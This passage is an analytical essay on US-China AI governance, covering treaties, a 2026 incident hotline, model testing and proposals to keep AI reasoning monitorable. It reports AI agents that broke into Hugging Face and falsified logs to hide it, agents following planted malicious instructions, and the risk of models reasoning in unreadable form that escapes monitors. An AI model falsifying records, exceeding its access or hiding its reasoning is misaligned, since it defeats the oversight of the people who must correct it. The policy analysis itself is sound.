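Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. A program's military purpose may be visible only in its inner workings, and the same kind of program could soon be in hospitals, banks and missile batteries. They suggest that states regulate behaviour instead of capabilities. Two governments could agree, for instance, that their AI agents must not enter each other's power grids. Engineers at a power company could detect an intrusion without inspecting anyone's model, though they might struggle to prove whose agent it was. The main drawback, which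 Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge, is that states can respond only after the damage is done.

Their forecast seems right for a treaty covering all military AI. It may be too pessimistic for narrower rules, since researchers are looking for ways to check particular facts about a large AI project without exposing the rest. But *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes open technical problems that would have to be solved before countries could show each other that their AI systems have agreed properties.

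### What harmony can still provide

Where states regulate civilian AI for their own reasons, they produce several things that would be useful in a later negotiation.

One condition is a common vocabulary. Chinese officials use "controllable" both for technology that foreigners cannot cut off and for AI that obeys its operator, so two diplomats could agree that AI must be controllable and mean different things. Standards bodies have begun to address this. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) cites ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard on AI concepts and terminology, as part of a basis for harmonising national rules.

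Rivals can also share some test methods. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) recall in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. An accidental explosion could have started a war, so the Americans were safer if Soviet weapons had the devices too. The early designs were also simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. A government that finds a reliable way to check whether an agent's written plan matches its actions might share it with rivals for the same reason.

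Other methods are riskier to share. A test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon contains information about such weapons, and some techniques for making AI safer also make it more capable. Bucknall and colleagues consider research on verification and common protocols more suitable for cooperation between rivals.

Domestic oversight also trains officials. An official who has spent three years testing chatbots knows that a developer can tune a model to the test questions, and would be a much better treaty inspector than a diplomat who has only read about it. The United States and the Soviet Union gained this kind of experience together during the Cold War, when they worked on nuclear verification methods in the Joint Verification Experiment. That work helped arms control negotiations.

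Finally, companies that already comply with rules at home may lobby for similar rules elsewhere. A developer that sells in China and Europe may have to prepare two sets of documents and pass two sets of tests. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) argues that certificates recognised in several countries would give companies easier access to foreign markets and spare them duplicate costs. Such companies will mostly want rules that are uniform and cheap to follow, and these may not be strict. They also have little reason to lobby for rules on how armies use AI.

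In the game, all this mainly reduces *c*, the performance lost by using AI that people can understand. That alone would not turn the military case into harmony, because a state that restricted alone would still end up with −2 even if *c* fell to zero. But it could make a repeated agreement considerably more stable. If *c* fell from 2 to 1, mutual restriction would be worth 2 points a year instead of 1, and the agreement could survive if discovery took up to nine years instead of four. Research that reduces this performance loss may therefore help arms control, even when nobody intends it to.

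### Would a common norm legitimise censorship?

China has the most developed system for making AI legible to the state, and it also practises censorship. If governments endorsed a norm that AI must be understandable to regulators, the CAC could present its filings as a model of good practice. A government elsewhere that wanted to control what chatbots say about an election could demand test accounts and lists of blocked words, and cite the norm when journalists objected. Keohane notes that cooperation can be harmful when some people conspire to exploit others, and here cooperation among states could harm their citizens.

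A norm can avoid much of this by specifying safety tests and leaving out rules on content. It could require developers to test whether a model will help someone disable a water plant, whether an agent uses only the computers it has permission to use, and whether its actions match its stated plan. The norm would not need to include any of the political risks in China's standard for generative AI. The CAC could still test for them at home, but it could not claim that the norm required it to.

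One way to decide what belongs in the norm is to ask whether governments that disagree about politics would fail a model for the same answer. Officials in Beijing and Brussels would both fail a model that explained how to poison a city's water, but they would disagree about a frank account of the 1989 crackdown in Tiananmen Square. The test works only if the governments have very different politics, since two governments that censor might easily agree on what to suppress.

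The norm should name specific acts, because words such as "stability" and "national security" can cover almost anything a government dislikes. It should also distinguish between the AI system and the people who use it. If couriers ask an agent to organise a strike, the agent's plan is also theirs, and an official who reads it knows whom to arrest. The norm could let regulators read the plans that agents make in tests but not real users' conversations.

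Even a carefully written norm cannot control how a government uses the skills it acquires. An official who learns to detect hidden instructions in a model can use the same skills to look for banned opinions. This makes little difference in China, where the state already has the staff and legal powers to do so. The danger is greater in a country that has no AI regulator yet and builds one with foreign help. Donors could reduce the risk by funding safety laboratories that have no power over what may be published, and by keeping them separate from the ministry that has that power.

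## What rival governments have agreed about transparent AI

In June 2019, ministers from the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and Russia, agreed that people harmed by an AI system should get plain information about "the factors, and the logic" behind its result so that they can challenge it. The G20's AI principles are not binding, and nobody checks whether members follow them, but rival governments were willing to endorse understandable AI, at least in words.

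Several other texts contain similar promises. None of those in the table binds the governments that endorsed it.

| Text | United States | China | Who should learn something | What they should learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles (2019, revised 2024) | Adhered | Not a party | People affected by a decision | Its main factors or logic |
| G20 principles (2019) | Endorsed | Endorsed | People affected by a decision | Its main factors or logic |
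| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics (2021) | Not a member then | Endorsed | Mainly people affected by a decision | How the system reached its result |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative (2023) | Took no part | Issued it | Not specified | How the system works and what it is likely to do |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Signed | Signed | Not specified | Developers' plans for handling dangerous capabilities |
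| UN resolution of March 2024 | Led | Co-sponsored | End users | That AI was involved, with an explanation |
| UN resolution of July 2024 | Co-sponsored | Led | Developing countries | How to build and use AI |

### Explanations for the public

If a bank's software rejected a woman's loan application, the bank could satisfy the G20 principle by telling her that her short employment history counted against her. She could then dispute the decision, but neither she nor a regulator would learn how the software might assess the next applicant.

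The G20 took its wording from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. When the OECD revised its version in 2024, it said people should also be told about data sources, but only "where feasible and useful". Developers often cannot explain a large language model's answers, so this exception covers the systems people understand least.

UNESCO's 193 member states went further in 2021 and defined explainability as "making intelligible and providing insight into the outcome of AI systems". Their definition includes how each part of the algorithm contributes to the outcome, which no developer of a large language model can explain today. The United States had left UNESCO in 2018 and took no part. It rejoined in 2023, then gave notice that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

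A government's endorsement of a principle is weak evidence that it will follow it. The UNESCO recommendation also rules out using AI for mass surveillance, and China endorsed it while its police operated one of the world's largest camera networks.

The two UN resolutions of 2024 are better evidence of political agreement, because the United States and China each co-sponsored the other's text. The American resolution promotes "transparency, predictability, reliability and understandability" in systems that make or support decisions affecting users. The Chinese one is mainly about helping poorer countries acquire skills, data and computing power. Both exclude military AI, so the governments did not have to settle whether the same principles apply to their armies.

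China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, comes closest to treating understanding AI as a safety measure. It urges developers to "improve the explainability and predictability of AI" and to build systems that people can review, monitor and trace, and it calls for AI to remain under human control. It doesn't specify who should do the reviewing, though under China's domestic rules that would mostly be the state.

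Two weeks later, the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. Unlike the other texts, it focuses on the most advanced models. The signatories encouraged developers to be open about their plans to "measure, monitor and mitigate potentially harmful capabilities". A company could do that by publishing its testing policy, without explaining how its model works.

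Most of these texts promise explanations to the public, but the filings and tests that governments require mostly inform officials. A government can therefore endorse every text in the table without its officials learning anything new, or run a strict filing system without giving the public the explanations it promised.

Most of these agreements are voluntary, but the Council of Europe's convention on AI binds the states that ratify it. It calls for "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" suited to the context. The United States signed it in 2024 but has not ratified it, and China has not signed.

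### A common definition for engineers

American and Chinese experts also work together on the joint AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The committee's vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, defines explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way people can understand. A note adds that an explanation should answer "why?" but need not show that the system chose the best course.

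The committee published two more detailed documents in 2025. ISO/IEC TS 6254 describes methods for explaining AI systems to different groups, such as users and policymakers, and ISO/IEC 12792 classifies the information that a supplier might disclose. Both are voluntary unless a government or a customer makes them a condition of sale.

These documents would help American and Chinese testers discuss explanations without misunderstanding each other, but would not help them determine whether a particular explanation is true. The definition also fits AI agents rather badly because it concerns results. An agent could delete a company's customer records, explain why clearly and accurately, and still count as explainable, whereas plan legibility would require it to give the explanation before deleting them.

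### The UN and China's proposed organisation

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two bodies to continue the discussion. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly report on AI's risks, opportunities and effects. The other is a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the Assembly scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Its topics include transparency, accountability and human oversight. Neither body can inspect a model or impose a rule, and both deal only with non-military AI.

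The United States opposed even this. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

China, by contrast, wants more international institutions. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai, to help countries share technology and align their rules and technical standards. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai a year later, Xi called for shared governance rules and standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The Daily Jagran (2026) reported that he also praised open-source AI and offered to help developing countries. He has also proposed an open-source community for the BRICS group of emerging economies.

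China's proposal for the organisation was mostly about access to AI and influence over the rules governing it. A poor country that received a free Chinese model could test it, but would not understand any better how it works.

The United States has moved further from such bodies since 2019. The first Trump administration endorsed the G20 principles, but the second has asked the G20 not to govern AI, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, said that the United States supported dialogue on AI but that it must not "drift toward global governance", a position that leaves room for an agreement with China alone.

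### How Washington and Beijing resumed talks

The first talks between the two governments went badly. Biden and Xi discussed the dangers of AI near San Francisco in November 2023, and their officials met in Switzerland in 2024. Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026) that the Chinese delegation dismissed American fears of runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thought Chinese officials naturally regarded any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. The presidents reached their understanding on nuclear weapons that November, but the next administration at first showed little interest in further talks.

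Its attitude changed in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, which alarmed both governments. In May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at a summit in Beijing that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). The countries have a common interest in this, since a criminal gang with such a model could rob banks in either. Bessent also thought that Beijing was willing to talk only because the United States was ahead. It is unclear what became of the protocol.

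On 20 September, US and Chinese economic officials, including Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, met in New York and discussed a channel for AI concerns, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry later said the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI as part of their economic and trade consultations. Trade consultations are an unusual setting for discussing runaway agents, and Chinese officials had earlier changed the subject from safety to trade in Switzerland.

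At their Washington summit later that week, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The American and Chinese statements had similar wording, apart from Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Neither statement contained a rule for AI developers. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Trump had written before the summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, while Xi said at the White House that AI must always be under human control.

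The governments also agreed to speed up separate work on military crisis communications. Analysts in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) called such steps important, despite the lack of a major breakthrough, because working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

### What counts as an incident, and who answers the phone

The White House did not say what would count as an incident. Before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, as Stan reported. It was also unclear what each government would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

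In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a Chinese technology policy consultant, said an AI agent that enters websites or other online systems without permission would be a likely trigger for using the channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI.

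These definitions would produce very different numbers of calls. An incident in which an agent briefly got into a Chinese university's website and did no damage would meet Triolo's test but not Chan's. A low threshold would give officials practice and reveal patterns, but officials could miss a serious warning among dozens of trivial ones. Each government might also worry that frequent reports would show its rival where its own companies' controls were weak.

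Governments must also learn about an incident before they can report it. Triolo said both countries would need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments. California already has such a rule, but its usual 15-day deadline would be too slow for a hotline. China's filing system covers public services, so it would be little help with an unreleased agent.

If an AI agent being tested in California shut down a Chengdu hospital's pharmacy computers, an American official might call Beijing to explain that it was an accident. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher cited in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wrote that it was unclear how either government could assure the other that it was not being deliberately attacked.

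The agent's records might help, but only if they are accurate. VOA reports that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Their written reasoning could be better evidence if it showed them pursuing a test score, but Chinese officials could not easily rule out that Americans had written it afterward. Readable reasoning would therefore be more useful to the government making the call than to the one receiving it, at least until someone finds a way to authenticate the text.

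The two governments have not said publicly who will staff the channel. Triolo expected it to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps from existing AI safety institutions. The United States could use the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the commerce department. China could use the AI Safety and Development Association, a network of Chinese research institutions formed in 2025. Experts at these bodies would understand an incident faster than trade officials would, but they might need permission from more senior people to say anything useful.

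A hotline also works only if the other side is willing to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined. Trade negotiators created the AI channel, so a dispute over tariffs or chips could affect it too. The current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

### Bessent's promise and the Shenzhen summit

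On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to share their methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. China's foreign ministry had described the dialogue only as an exchange of views on risks and benefits, so it is safer to treat the sharing of testing methods as an American expectation than as an agreed plan.

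Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The day before, Xi had asked the region's economies for closer coordination on AI (Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*). In his meeting with Trump, he called on their two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks. Trump told the summit's leaders that AI had "some bad elements" to manage but that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and would not allow it.

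Trump sounded more cooperative on Fox News the same day, saying that he and Xi both wanted rules for safety and would work together on reasonable ones (The Standard, *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*). These statements are compatible if Trump objects to global rules but not to a deal between two governments. Kratsios made the same distinction in September.

The summit added few public details. The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, but EconoTimes found no specific safety mechanism in it. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) noted that a new American restriction on China's access to advanced chips took effect on the day the leaders met.

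Bessent said the next day that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. In the same interview, reported by Reuters, he called American companies' technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Trump offered to work with China on safeguards but added that "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

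News reports from the rest of November don't define "incident", name the people at either end of the channel, or make clear whether officials exchanged any testing methods in Shenzhen. The leaders' next chance to settle these questions was the G20 summit in Miami in December.

So far, the 2026 talks have produced an agreement to report accidents and an American promise to compare tests. Neither requires anyone to understand how a model reasons, and neither does the emphasis on human control that Xi and Bessent share.

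### Is testing the nearest common ground?

China tests generative models before the public can use them. The United States has no general law requiring this, but CAISI and its predecessor have tested some models before release since 2024, under voluntary agreements with companies. Testing a model reveals less about it than inspecting its weights, and officials can explain how they test without handing over a model.

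However, the two countries test for different things. Chinese testers mainly check whether a chatbot's answers are politically and socially acceptable, while CAISI's testers focus more on whether a model can help someone break into a power company or make a biological weapon. Exchanging testing manuals would teach the Americans a lot about censorship, but it might also show the Chinese how to measure a model's value as a weapon.

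The common ground therefore covers only some kinds of testing. It probably includes tests of whether an agent stays within its permissions, whether strangers can trick it into following malicious instructions, and whether its safeguards survive determined attempts to get round them. Both governments would want a developer to fix failures on these tests. An agent that stays within its permissions will also cause fewer calls on the incident channel.

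The United States has already tested Chinese models without an agreement. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek models, whose weights anyone can download. It found that agents built on one of them were, on average, 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were processing. CAISI also measured how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. Chinese officials could reasonably find the security result useful but regard the test of political narratives as an attack, which suggests that an exchange would work better if it left politics out.

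Even friendly governments find it hard to compare AI test results. In November 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers tried the same Meta model on the same subjects, as a pilot for an international network of AI safety institutes. They found that small differences in how they ran a test could noticeably change the score. China does not belong to the network, but Chinese and American testers could start by repeating this exercise on an open-weight model that neither government considers sensitive and publishing the reasons their scores differed.

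An exchange of practices would fall well short of a shared standard, since officials could describe their methods every year without accepting each other's results or delaying a release. The agreement would also be fairly shallow, because both countries already run such tests for their own reasons, but it might be all that current politics allows. In an AFP report carried by The Straits Times, Chan called an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the September summit's limited results might be close to the most the relationship could support, according to VOA.

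### Proposals to keep AI reasoning readable

Researchers have proposed going further than testing. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues from AI companies, universities and the UK's AI Security Institute argued that the written reasoning of current models gives supervisors a valuable but fragile way to notice bad intentions. Developers could lose it by accident if further training led a model to write its reasoning in a private shorthand, or if a new design let it reason in strings of numbers that never become words. They recommended that developers measure how well people can monitor each model's reasoning and consider the results before they train or release it.

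Their recommendations were for developers, not states. Later that year, *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), from the American think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, considered voluntary commitments, national laws and international agreements. Much depends on the "monitorability tax", its term for the performance a developer gives up to keep its model's reasoning readable. Companies may accept a small tax for their own benefit, but they will probably accept a large one only under a joint rule.

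Chinese and Western scientists have jointly endorsed a related idea. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, a group that included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao proposed several red lines for AI, such as copying itself without permission and helping to build weapons of mass destruction. They also proposed that no AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it would or could cross the other lines. Checking for this would require more than an ordinary behavioural test, because a deceptive system might pass one. But it would not necessarily require the system's plans to be readable, since a developer might find another way to detect deception.

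No government has publicly endorsed an international rule that AI reasoning or plans must remain readable. Some of the British institute's staff helped write the 2025 paper on monitoring, but this did not make its recommendations British policy. The European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models are harder to monitor. In the United States, some politicians who fear a loss of control want an immediate halt to advanced AI development. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called in November for a pause in that development and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA.

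Governments could probably agree on a rule requiring readable reasoning most easily now, while many leading models still reason in words. Few developers would have to change their designs, so the rule would also achieve the least now. It would first be seriously tested when a company found that a model reasoning in numbers could do the same work for half the price, and its government had to decide whether to forbid that model.
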